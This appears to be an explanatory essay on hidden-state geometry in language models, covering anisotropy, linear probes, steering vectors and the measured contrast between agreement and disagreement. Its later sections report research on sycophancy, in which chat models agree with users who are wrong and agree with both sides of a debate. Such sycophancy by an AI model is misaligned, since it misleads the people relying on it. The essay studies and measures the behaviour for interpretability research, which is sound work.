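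Removing these components also made it easier to match sentences by meaning, because the dominant directions had obscured information that the states already contained. The study used cosine similarity to match each sentence to one about the same property among 40 candidates in another language. Halfway through Llama's layers, the success rate rose from 23% to 61%, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

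Even after correction for anisotropy, sentences about properties such as hot and cold are more similar to each other than sentences from different domains are, reasonably enough, since both concern temperature. The results are averages over all pairs in the domain, including pairs such as hot and warm, so they don't show whether opposites are more similar than other neighbours. They do suggest that the high cosine has two sources, a component shared by nearly all text and a smaller one, shared by text on the same topic, that remains after correction.

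Whitened distances produced a very different order. Exact translations were closest, followed by opposites such as "The object is hot" and "The object is cold". Sentences that expressed the same property in different words, such as "The object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature", were on average the farthest apart. A researcher who relied on whitened distance might conclude that the model distinguishes hot from cold less clearly than it distinguishes two ways of saying "hot". Godoy Ortiz argues that this happens because wording varies along directions in which the states as a whole vary little, and whitening magnifies those directions.

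*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compares 100 hateful and 100 non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US presidential election, which comes closer to a contrast in attitude. The study averaged each tweet's final-layer states in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight next-token model from OpenAI, and in BERT-large. It then divided the typical cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between tweets from different classes by the typical distance within a class. The ratio was 1.012 for both models, where 1 means no separation.

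The same models separated sentences about computer science from lines by Shakespeare with ratios of 1.41 and 1.49, and information security from theory of computation with ratios of 1.36 and 1.51. Ponde and colleagues interpret the results as showing that separation declines as concepts become harder for people to distinguish. But BERT separated the two technical subjects slightly better than computer science and Shakespeare, so the trend isn't consistent. The texts within each academic pair also differ in vocabulary, while both sets of tweets come from one political debate.

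The figure of 1.012 is a ratio of distances, and one shouldn't confuse it with a cosine between category means. If every state has length 1 and both distances are averages over pairs of different texts, the ratio equals

1 + ‖A − D‖² / (2V),

where V is the average squared distance of the states from their own class mean. A ratio of 1.012 then means that the two class means are about 0.15 times as far apart as a typical state is from its class mean.

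A ratio that small doesn't show that the classes overlap. If the states scatter evenly in 10 directions, the class means are half a standard deviation apart along the line between them. If the same scatter is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, they are almost five standard deviations apart, because less of it lies along that line. Ordinary distances also include variation in topic, length and wording, so the ratio can be small even when the classes differ clearly.

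A ratio this close to 1 is also sensitive to how it is calculated. With 100 texts per class, counting each text's zero distance to itself in the within-class average would give a ratio of about 1.01 even if the labels were random.

Ponde and colleagues also compared how the states varied within each class. Using a permutation test, they found a marginal difference in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) and none in BERT (p = 0.13). Telling the models to classify each tweet as hate speech didn't increase the separation. The researchers acknowledge that classification may still be possible and that other layers might contain structure they didn't measure. The labels are also debatable, since the hateful examples include "Worship of dictator trump", which many readers would call a political insult.

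Acevedo and colleagues compared sentences with their paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3, a next-token model with 671 billion parameters, without using cosines. They checked whether each sentence had the same nearest neighbours among the sentences as its paraphrase had among the paraphrases. This measure depends only on the order of distances, so adding a constant vector to every state, such as the 10e₀ in the first example, wouldn't change it.

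In one experiment, researchers averaged the hidden states of each English sentence's translations into six other languages. When they removed the component along this average from the sentence and its paraphrase, the similarity between the two fell sharply, mainly in the central layers. Removing the component along an unrelated sentence's average had a smaller effect. The averages therefore contain information about the meaning of particular sentences, which supports using category means even though they all share a large component. The experiment used paraphrases rather than opposites, so it doesn't show how far apart the averages for "I agree" and "I disagree" would be.

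### Whether next-token training is the cause

BERT learned to predict missing words from the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. Yet it had the same ratio of 1.012 for hate speech as GPT-OSS-20B, and its states are anisotropic too. This suggests that next-token training isn't the only reason for high cosines or weak separation between opposites.

Models with the same kind of training can also differ considerably. BERT and RoBERTa both learned to predict hidden words, but in Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements, the highest average cosine in any layer was 0.51 for BERT and 0.75 for RoBERTa. That gap is larger than the one between RoBERTa and GPT-2, whose highest average was 0.89.

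But BERT is also trained to predict tokens using softmax and cross-entropy, so evidence from BERT doesn't rule out a broader explanation based on this kind of training. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) summarises one such explanation from Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021), who attribute anisotropy to training repeatedly pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in a consistent direction.

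The gradient shows how this can happen. After a prediction from the state h, gradient descent changes the unembedding vector of each token v by an amount proportional to

(y − P(v))h,

where y is 1 if v came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that almost never comes next, y is nearly always 0, so every step moves its vector away from the current hidden state. Over many contexts, rare tokens all move away from the average hidden state and end up pointing in similar directions. A component of h that points away from them then lowers thousands of unwanted scores at once. This component is useful in nearly every context, so it could become part of almost every hidden state.

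If this explanation is right, prediction training raises the cosine between "I agree" and "I disagree", but also between unrelated texts. The cause would be the many words that follow neither phrase. Premise 1, which concerns the words that follow both, would explain little of the increase.

Godey and colleagues argue that rare tokens can't be the whole explanation. They measured anisotropy in models that read and predict single characters or bytes, whose vocabularies are too small to contain many rare tokens. These models had cosines at least as high as ordinary language models. Speech transformers were also anisotropic, with an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every model tested. Most vision transformers were anisotropic too, but most convolutional image models were not.

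The researchers suspect that the attention mechanism causes anisotropy. In an untrained transformer block, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs. Adding a large constant vector to the inputs made attention concentrate on fewer positions. As a version of BERT trained, its attention became more concentrated while the vectors that attention uses to choose positions drifted along shared directions. Training may therefore produce anisotropy because concentrated attention is useful.

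The title's claim that anisotropy is "inherent" to self-attention goes further than this evidence supports. One vision transformer in the study, MiT, had almost no anisotropy, and another, ViT, had little. Ethayarajh also found anisotropy in ELMo, an older language model that uses recurrent networks instead of self-attention. Self-attention seems neither necessary nor sufficient for anisotropy. More likely, several mechanisms can produce a large shared component, and next-token training is one setting where they operate.

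Next-token training could also bring particular contexts closer together, beyond this general effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-based Embeddings* that this training pulls the final hidden state towards the unembedding vector of the observed next token and pushes it away from those of other tokens. In one of their two example sentences, a merger has gone through and the CEO says the deal was "done". In the other, a patient is stable and the surgeon says the procedure was "done". Just before "done", the two hidden states may be close even though the sentences have little else in common.

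This is essentially premise 2, and it would apply to opposites that precede the same word. The example is an argument about what may happen and includes no measured cosine. The study's supporting experiment split long documents in two and used states from each layer to match the halves. Hidden states did well only in the earliest layers, while the value vectors that attention reads from each position did better in deeper layers. That fits the view that late hidden states mainly encode information about the next token, but anisotropy could also cause poor matching.

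A more specific test would compare the final-layer hidden states of three kinds of pair: opposites followed by the same word, opposites followed by different words (such as "right" and "wrong"), and unrelated texts followed by the same word. If the shared next word explains the similarity, unrelated texts followed by the same word should score about as high as opposites followed by the same word, and opposites followed by different words should score lower. Testing only "I agree" and "I disagree" can't separate the effect of the next word from the effect of shared wording and topic.

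The best evidence that the training objective itself affects anisotropy comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*. They trained matched pairs of language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from scratch, giving both members of a pair the same number of training tokens. One model used the ordinary next-token loss. The other also had to predict a hidden state:

total loss = next-token loss + λ(1 − cos(P(h), z)).

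Here h is the final hidden state at one position, P is a small trained network, and z is the next token's hidden state at an early layer, about a fifth of the way through the model. The weight λ was about 1. Unlike a token's fixed embedding, z depends on the preceding text, so the target for "with" can differ after "agree" and "disagree". This might reward the model for keeping the stance in its final state.

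With the ordinary loss, the average cosine between random final states rose steadily during training. Adding the extra loss slowed the rise but didn't stop it, so the training objective does influence how similar hidden states are. Because the average is over random pairs of tokens, it can't show whether opposites moved apart more than other pairs did.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the next-token loss, which hardly changes when the hidden state h moves in directions that don't affect the scores of likely tokens. This agrees with the separation bound, which allows many arrangements of the states that give equally good predictions. But this insensitivity doesn't explain why the states become more aligned rather than more spread out. Something else, such as rare tokens or attention, has to cause the alignment.

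Their results also suggest that the high cosines do little harm in themselves. In one test, the researchers directly penalised high cosines between the states of different tokens, without asking the model to predict anything extra. The average score on five benchmarks was 20.8, compared with 21.1 for ordinary training and 23.6 for NITP, which also trains the model to predict the next token's hidden state. NITP improved results on 23 of 25 tasks that used the hidden states as sentence representations. The next-token loss on held-out text stayed about the same, so next-token prediction doesn't require the geometry that ordinary training produces.

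## What linear probes show about opposites

According to premise 4, nothing can tell two categories apart when their directions are nearly identical. In the example, the opposites had a cosine of 0.98 because they shared a large component. The premise therefore depends on whether a linear probe can still find the contrast between them despite the scatter of individual hidden states.

### How far apart the means have to be

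A linear probe's bias term cancels any component that the hidden states for agreement and disagreement share. The probe's accuracy therefore depends only on the gap between the two average scores and the spread of scores around each average. The gap is w·(A − D), where w is the probe's weight vector and A and D are the average hidden states for agreement and disagreement.

The lowest possible error has a simple formula if the two categories are equally common and their states have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. Give w a length of 1. The scores in each category then form a bell curve of width σ, and the two curves are furthest apart when w points along A − D. The best boundary lies halfway between them. The probe makes an error when noise carries a state more than half the distance between the means in the wrong direction, so

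lowest error = Φ(−d′/2), with d′ = ‖A − D‖ / σ,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Nonlinear methods can't do better here, because the best possible boundary between two such categories is flat.

In the 0.98 example, the means are 2 apart.

| Noise σ | d′ | Lowest error | Cosine between the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | About 3 in 10 million | 0.98 |
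| 0.5 | 4 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 16% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 31% | 0.98 |

The 31% error in the last row applies only to single texts. Averaging the states of 25 independent texts with the same stance divides the noise by five, which reduces the error to 0.6%.

For the hateful and non-hateful tweets with a distance ratio of 1.012, the formula gives a minimum error of 40% if the states scatter evenly in 10 directions and 0.7% if they scatter evenly in 1,000.

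### Uneven noise and small samples

Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, so the choice of probe matters. A difference-of-means probe uses A − D as its weight vector, so it weights each direction by how much the means differ along it, regardless of how noisy that direction is. Logistic regression fits the weights that best predict the labels. If both categories are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, its weights approach Σ⁻¹(A − D) as the sample grows, which gives noisy directions less weight.

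Suppose the two categories' means differ by 2 along e₁ and by 2 along e₂, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 along e₁ and 5 along e₂. The difference-of-means probe weights both directions equally and misclassifies 35% of states. Logistic regression relies almost entirely on e₁ and misclassifies 2%. A researcher who used only the first probe might wrongly conclude that the model barely distinguishes the categories.

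Logistic regression can also use a direction along which the categories have the same mean. Suppose the means for agreement and disagreement differ by 2 along e₁ only, but the noise has a standard deviation of 2 along both e₁ and e₂, with a correlation of 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cancels much of the noise and lowers the error from 31% to 13%. The resulting weight vector points partly along e₂, so an accurate probe's weights can differ considerably from the contrast direction.

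Both methods have trouble with small samples. With 4,096 dimensions, equal noise in every direction and d′ = 2, a difference-of-means probe fitted to 100 texts per category would misclassify about 41% of new texts, because the noise in its estimated means is much larger than the contrast. With 10,000 texts per category, it would misclassify about 18%, close to the minimum of 16%. Logistic regression can overfit a small sample. If there are no more texts than dimensions, a flat boundary can normally separate them perfectly even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on new texts is informative. A strong penalty on large weights reduces overfitting and moves the weights towards the difference of means.

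### Separation in trained models

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, looked for flat boundaries between scientific fields in 11 next-token models, from GPT-2 to a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They compared six fields in pairs, using the hidden state at the last token of each abstract. Most pairs were perfectly separable, especially in later layers. The usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering.

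The researchers excluded two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts because some of the models have more than 4,000 dimensions, which would have made separation trivial. They also found that larger models separate the fields better, but larger models usually have more dimensions, which makes any set of labels easier to separate.

Masking the rarest words first tested whether the separation depended on specialist vocabulary. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable after 10% masking, while most other pairs of fields remained highly separable until 50–60%. This suggests that the separation didn't come from a few technical terms. But scientific fields differ in much more than one property, so they are an easier test than "I agree" and "I disagree".

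True and false statements are a closer comparison. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025) took simple factual statements about which language someone speaks and made false versions by swapping in another language. In Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in all middle and late layers. If the states were Gaussian with equal covariance, this accuracy would put the two groups' means at least 3.3 standard deviations apart along the classifier's direction.

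### Why training might separate true from false

Next-token training could produce this separation because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event happened. Only 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label were false, but two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false mentions occurred independently. Detecting one false claim can therefore help a model predict the next claim slightly better.

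The researchers isolated this incentive in an artificial language. Each sequence contains a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, much like "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that knows which case applies has a lower loss on the second attribute, and with many possible attributes the saving approaches

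−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.99, the gain is only about 0.056, similar to the gain from distinguishing "I agree" from "I disagree" in the invented example of "with" and "that". This was still enough for truth to become linearly readable in a one-layer transformer. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, and truth became readable after about 7,500. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute when the first pair was false. When every sequence was true, so there was nothing to gain from separating true from false, the separation didn't appear.

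In their simplified model, the shared component helps separate true pairs from false ones. Attention combines what the model has memorised about the subject with the attribute it has just read. If they match, parts of the two contributions cancel, so the hidden state is shorter after a true pair than after a false one, but no flat boundary separates the two cases yet. Normalisation then rescales each state to a standard length, which enlarges the shared component more after a true pair because the rest of the state is smaller.

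For example, suppose every state has a fixed component of length 1, plus a perpendicular remainder of length 0.5 in true contexts and 2 in false ones. Rescaling each state to length 1 makes the fixed component 0.89 in true contexts and 0.45 in false ones, so a linear probe can distinguish them.

The experiment also shows that a model can compute a distinction before it helps with prediction. The token after the first attribute is a randomly chosen subject, so whether the attribute was correct doesn't help predict it. In some runs with more than one layer, the model still computed truth at the first attribute and later copied it to the second subject. In other runs with the same training objective, the second subject's position gathered the information directly by attention.

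Ravfogel and colleagues describe this as one possible mechanism, and probably not the only one. In their model, "true" means little more than matching the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in training. They also got similar results from small transformers trained on pairs of natural-language statements, but they had constructed each pair so that its statements were either both true or both false.

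### What else a probe may be reading

High accuracy doesn't establish that a probe detects the property its labels name. If the agreeing replies in a dataset are mostly about roads and the disagreeing ones mostly about taxes, a probe could score well by detecting the topic. Even with matched topics, it might detect the word "disagree" but miss disagreement phrased as "I can't accept that".

Control tasks, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, test how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The researcher assigns arbitrary labels to words and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. A probe that does nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones can probably learn almost anything from the states, so its success is weak evidence of how the model organises them. Linear probes are less prone to memorising than large neural networks. But a control task can't detect a confound such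 as topic, because topic is present in the states and predicts the real labels.

Held-out wordings and topics better test whether a probe detects opposite meanings or only cues from particular words and topics. A researcher can train a probe on "I agree" and "I disagree" in discussions of roads, then test it on "You're right" and "That's wrong" in discussions of taxes. Randomly splitting one set of similar sentences is not enough, because the same cues then appear in both the training and test sets.

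A probe's scores may also reflect how confident the model is about its next token. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained linear probes to detect tokens that a model predicts badly. In GPT-2, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss on each token. The correlation fell to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for the model's highest next-token probability and the norm of the hidden state, and to 0.211 when Carmichael also controlled for how evenly the model spread its predictions. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation.

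The share would probably be smaller for agreement, because loss is closely tied to confidence by definition. Still, if agreeing replies tend to be more predictable than disagreeing ones, a probe meant to detect agreement could be measuring confidence instead, and it would then fail on a predictable disagreement. Controlling for the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" would instead test whether the hidden state contains anything about the stance that the output doesn't already reveal. Premise 4 doesn't require this, since a probe that reads those probabilities can still tell the opposites apart.

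Carmichael's results give some support to the worry that training can make a distinction harder to read, although the probes' target was prediction error rather than opposite meanings. In Pythia 1.4B, the correlation that remained after the controls fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, with a temporary recovery to 0.214, while the model's predictions kept improving. Nonlinear probes recovered little of the loss. The similarly sized Pythia 1B ended at 0.246. Good next-token prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that every useful distinction remains easy to read.

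### Negation can reverse a probe

A probe for truth can work on "Paris is in France" but fail on "Paris is not in Italy", although both statements are true. Ravfogel and colleagues cite *The Geometry of Truth* as evidence that the part of the hidden state that separates true from false can shift when a statement is negated. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), is one of the studies that found that truth and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) occupy distinct subspaces.

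A small model shows how the failure can arise. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose that, apart from shared components, the hidden state is

t·g + t·p·q,

where g and q are perpendicular vectors. Among affirmative statements, the true and false means differ by 2(g + q), so a difference-of-means probe has weights proportional to g + q. Among negated statements, the means differ by 2(g − q), and the gap in the probe's scores is proportional to

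(g + q)·(g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖².

If g is longer than q, the probe still separates true negated statements from false ones, but with a smaller gap. If they are equally long, the gap disappears. If q is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this whenever g isn't zero, because q cancels from the difference between the means.

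Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, 2026) tested negation on pairs of harmful and safe statements about social groups. They used Contrast-Consistent Search, an earlier method that trains a linear probe without truth labels. The method appends "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trains the probe to give the two versions opposite, confident scores. Sadiekh and colleagues then checked whether accepting a statement went together with rejecting its opposite.

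In one of their datasets, each pair differed by a negation. The word "not" appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only this word would be about 53% accurate. The researchers also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed their two measures of consistency by 0.27 and 0.32 on average, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 when they included some pairs that expressed the opposition by rephrasing. The probes therefore seemed to respond to the meaning of the negation, at least in the layers where their accuracy was 62.5% or more, which were the only ones compared.

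Most layers didn't separate harmful from safe statements well. In models with at least two billion parameters, 28% of layers reached 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. The remaining layers may still encode the distinction, because the probes were trained without the harmful and safe labels and may have fit another contrast that also matches "Yes" and "No". Several of the smaller models also weren't next-token models. A supervised probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements would be a fairer test of linear separability.

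### Whether the model uses the direction

Researchers can test whether a model uses the distinction a probe finds by changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output. Ravfogel and colleagues added three times the difference between the true and false means to every state in layer 11 of Llama 3 8B. Before the intervention, putting two false sentences in front of a factual statement made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely than putting true sentences there. Adding the vector tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

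This is much better evidence than probe accuracy that the model uses the direction. But a large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output, so a convincing test also adds random vectors of the same length for comparison. Removing a direction tests whether the model relies on it. If removing A − D stops a model from predicting "right" and "wrong" but it predicts other words as well as before, it probably relied on that direction for the verdict. If nothing changes, the model may have a copy of the information elsewhere.

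*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when a dataset's positive and negative states are better separated, and when the differences within individual pairs point in similar directions. A researcher can measure both properties before using A − D to steer.

### Hewitt's case against relying on linear directions

Researchers who use one direction for both probing and steering usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tests two claims that Chris Olah of Anthropic made in 2024. One is that the sum of two concepts' vectors represents their combination, and the other is that a longer vector represents a more intense or more certain version of the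 same concept.

Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment. If length meant intensity, the vector should have produced weaker and stronger versions of one behaviour. He also found two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third task. He concludes that researchers should expect a network to process any intervention in complex ways, and should rely on careful evaluations instead of assuming linearity.

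If adding A − D makes a model agree, adding twice as much won't necessarily make it agree more strongly, and subtracting A − D won't necessarily make it disagree, so both effects have to be tested.

Hewitt anticipates the objection that his vectors, which he searched for because of their strange effects, may have little to do with the states a model produces when it reads ordinary text. He sees no reason to consider differences of means more natural, and notes that vectors found by gradient descent often steer better. He asks critics to define "natural" precisely, and accepts that a suitable definition may exist. One candidate is to count only interventions that keep the hidden state within the range that ordinary text produces. Optimised vectors could fail that test, and so could a difference of means multiplied by three.

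Geometry may explain part of the result with four lengths. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that steering changes both a hidden state's length and its angle to the concept direction. If a state has length 50 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it, adding the vector at lengths of 10, 50 and 200 turns the state by about 11, 45 and 76 degrees. The model normalises the state before processing it further, so these are three quite different inputs. A LessWrong post, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering Through Angle*, mentions the related criticism that adding vectors can push states outside their normal range. The geometry makes Hewitt's result less surprising, but it doesn't support the claim that length means intensity.

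A more successful reply defends a weaker hypothesis. Hewitt acknowledges that his experiments don't rule out truly linear directions for some concepts, and he agrees that linear probes work well. A probe for agreement needs only a flat boundary between the states that real texts produce. It can work even if the model doesn't respond linearly to an added vector and other concepts don't have directions of their own. Hewitt's experiments therefore don't undermine the probe results against premise 4, but they are a good reason to test any steering vector at several strengths and in both directions.

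## Agreement and disagreement measured inside language models

No published study appears to give the cosine between the average hidden state for agreement (A) and the average for disagreement (D). Researchers who study agreement usually want a steering vector, so they subtract one average from the other and report results for the difference. The claim that A and D point in almost the same direction is therefore still untested, even though this pair is the example that makes people worry about opposites.

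The evidence is better on whether a linear probe can separate agreement from disagreement. Most of it comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to flatter users or to agree with them when they are wrong. The argument predicts similar hidden states only where agreement and disagreement lead to the same next word, so each result's relevance depends on where in the text the researchers measured the states.

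### Agreement without the word "agree"

Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote short conversations in which a user states an answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and asks the model what it thinks. The reply either repeats the user's answer or gives a different one. Repeating a correct answer counts as genuine agreement, and repeating a wrong one counts as sycophantic agreement. The nine datasets cover arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. The researchers used only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

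To find a direction for each kind of agreement, they took the hidden state at the last token of each reply, averaged it over the replies that show that kind of agreement, and subtracted the average over all other replies. A typical reply is "I think 18-12 = 5", so a classifier can't succeed by detecting the word "agree" or "disagree".

The table shows how a classifier sorted 40,000 replies using hidden states from early layers (5 to 20) of Llama 3.3 70B.

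| Actual reply | Classified as sycophantic agreement | Classified as genuine agreement | Classified as disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 5,763 | 4,213 | 24 |
| Genuine agreement | 5,072 | 4,914 | 14 |
| Disagreement | 2 | 40 | 19,958 |

The classifier barely distinguished the two kinds of agreement, with 53% accuracy, but it mislabelled agreement as disagreement or the reverse in only 80 cases (0.2%). The study's analyses are all linear, so agreement and disagreement are linearly separable here. If the scores formed two bell curves of equal width, their centres would be almost six standard deviations apart.

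This result is more important because the measurement was taken at the end of the reply. The text that comes next depends mainly on the format of the conversation, and hardly at all on whether the reply agreed with the user. If hidden states kept only the information needed to predict the next token (premise 3), the classifier should have failed.

The distinction was easier to read at some token positions than at others. The researchers measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random example of a behaviour scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At layer 30 of the same model, the AUROC at the end of the reply was 0.97 for arithmetic and 1.00 for general factual claims. Two tokens earlier, it was only 0.68 for arithmetic and 0.56 for factual claims.

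Repetition could explain the result in early layers more simply than stance does. In these conversations, agreeing always means repeating the user's answer, so the early layers might only detect that the same number or name has appeared twice. The experiment shows that hidden states differ between replies that match the user's claim and replies that don't. That is only part of what agreement means, since someone can say "I agree" without repeating anything.

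### What the cosine of 0.99 measures

The cosine of about 0.99 between genuine and sycophantic agreement, mentioned at the start, comes from layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B. It is evidence that agreement and disagreement have different average states.

To see why, let s be a component that all replies share. Suppose agreement adds a vector u to it and disagreement subtracts u. Genuine agreement also adds a vector k, and sycophantic agreement subtracts k. If half of the replies disagree and each kind of agreement makes up a quarter, subtracting the average of all other replies gives

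genuine direction = (4/3)(u + k), sycophantic direction = (4/3)(u − k).

If u and k are perpendicular, the cosine between these directions is

(‖u‖² − ‖k‖²) / (‖u‖² + ‖k‖²).

The cosine is close to 1 only if u is much longer than k. At 0.99, u is 14 times as long as k, so agreement and disagreement are much further apart than the two kinds of agreement. If agreement and disagreement had the same average state, u would be zero and the cosine would be −1.

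The algebra doesn't determine the cosine between A and D themselves, because s cancels from both directions. If s is long enough, that cosine could still be close to 1.

After layer 10, the directions for the two kinds of agreement diverge, and by layer 25 their cosine is about 0.07. In the simple model, k is then 93% as long as u, meaning that whether the user was right has become almost as prominent as whether the reply agreed. The directions can diverge in this way without the contrast between agreement and disagreement shrinking. From layer 30, they partly realign.

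These cosines compare the main direction that each kind of agreement shares across the nine datasets, so the algebra is only an approximation. But the researchers found much the same pattern within individual datasets, where the cosine fell below 0.2 in the middle layers, and in four other models.

The AUROC scores also fit this explanation. In layers 5 to 15 of the Qwen model, they were about 0.6 to 0.8 for the two kinds of agreement. Even a detector that always ranked agreement above disagreement would score only 0.83 if it couldn't distinguish agreement with a user who was right from agreement with one who was wrong, because it would order the two kinds at random. In layers 20 to 30, the scores rose above 0.97.

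### Steering one kind of agreement

If sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this by adding a direction, multiplied by four, to the hidden states while the model ran. In Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers tested. The largest change in any other behaviour averaged 1.0 point. Subtracting the genuine direction changed genuine agreement by 8.7 points, and the largest side effect was 0.4 points. The effects first appeared around layer 20, after the two directions had begun to diverge.

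But the model could pass this test without treating the two kinds of agreement differently, because before steering it agreed with every correct claim and almost no wrong ones. A vector that simply made the model agree more would increase sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement at its maximum. A vector that made it agree less would reduce genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero.

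A second test, on questions about common misconceptions, left room for both kinds of agreement to change. Before steering, 49.8% of the model's outputs agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with true claims. Adding 32 times the sycophantic direction raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 points and agreement with true claims by 0.1. Adding 32 times the genuine direction raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points, respectively. This is better evidence that the directions have separate effects, although the effects are small for such a strong intervention.

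Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, checked for unwanted side effects by having users take both sides of a topic. In one conversation, the user says cats are better pets than dogs, and in another, that dogs are better. Llama 3 8B agreed with both sides on seven of 25 topics, with an average agreement rate of 93%. It also agreed with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, about 96% of the time.

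Buchan's steering vector was the ordinary contrast between agreement and disagreement, measured at layer 8 on the last token before the reply. Adding this vector at double strength, in the direction of disagreement, reduced agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics and by 14% on the correct factual statements, so the effect wasn't specific to sycophancy.

### Distinct subspaces and an equal projection

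Buchan also examined whether the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. For each kind, he found the main directions along which the hidden states vary, then compared the subspaces these directions span. On a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones, the similarity was 0.20 with five directions and 0.15 with ten. Yet the steering vector projected almost equally onto both subspaces. With ten directions, 31% of the vector's squared length lay in the sycophantic subspace and 33% in the factual one.

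These results are compatible. Suppose the states for sycophantic agreement vary only along e₁ and e₂, and those for factual agreement only along e₃ and e₄. The two subspaces are perpendicular, but the vector e₁ + e₃ has half of its squared length in each. Moving the states along that vector would affect both kinds of agreement equally, even if a probe could easily tell them apart.

How researchers build a steering vector partly determines whether it can target one kind of agreement. In the notation above, pooling equal numbers of genuine and sycophantic agreements cancels k, so the contrast with disagreement contains only u. Buchan pooled different kinds of agreement in this way. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrasted each kind with everything else, which gives u + k and u − k and preserves the difference. A model can therefore represent two kinds of agreement differently even though a general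 agreement vector changes both.

The evidence for distinct subspaces is weaker than the similarity scores suggest. The sycophantic states come from seven topics, mostly preferences such as tea or coffee, and the factual states come from six other topics, such as evolution and the moon landing. This difference in topics alone could make the states vary along different directions. Random splits of the same states gave a higher similarity of 0.32, but they would normally put the same topics into both halves, so a better control would split the states by topic.

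It is also unclear why the same vector affected sycophantic agreement so much more than agreement with factual statements. Buchan suggests that the difference may arise while the model generates its reply, or in individual attention heads whose signals are diluted in the full hidden state. A simpler possibility is that the model was more certain about the facts. An agreement rate of 93% corresponds to log-odds of 2.6, and lowering them by 5 would leave a rate of 8%. If the log-odds for a factual statement started at 7 (a rate of 99.9%), the same reduction would leave 88%. Buchan ran only 20 trials per statement, too few to reliably distinguish 96% from 99.9%.

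In this experiment, agreement and disagreement also lead to different next words, because the prompt asks for "YES" or "NO". Some of the contrast may therefore reflect the model's predicted next word. But hidden states at layer 8 predicted agreement on new topics better than those at layer 24, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.72. If the contrast reflected only the predicted word, the later layer would probably do better.

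### How a user's opinion reaches the next word

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced how a user's opinion reaches the token where it changes the model's answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user endorsed a wrong option. Each prompt ended with the beginning of a reply, so the next token would be the letter of the model's answer.

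The researchers ran each question with and without the user's opinion. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the last token's hidden state from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this restored the correct answer, the replaced state at that layer must have contained information responsible for the error.

Replacing the last token's state in the early layers had little effect, because later layers could still retrieve the opinion from earlier tokens through attention. From about layer 12, the replacement began to restore the correct answer. But when the researchers applied the model's output layer directly to the hidden states, all four options had almost equal probabilities up to layer 16. For several layers, therefore, the last token's state contained the user's opinion but did not yet favour any answer.

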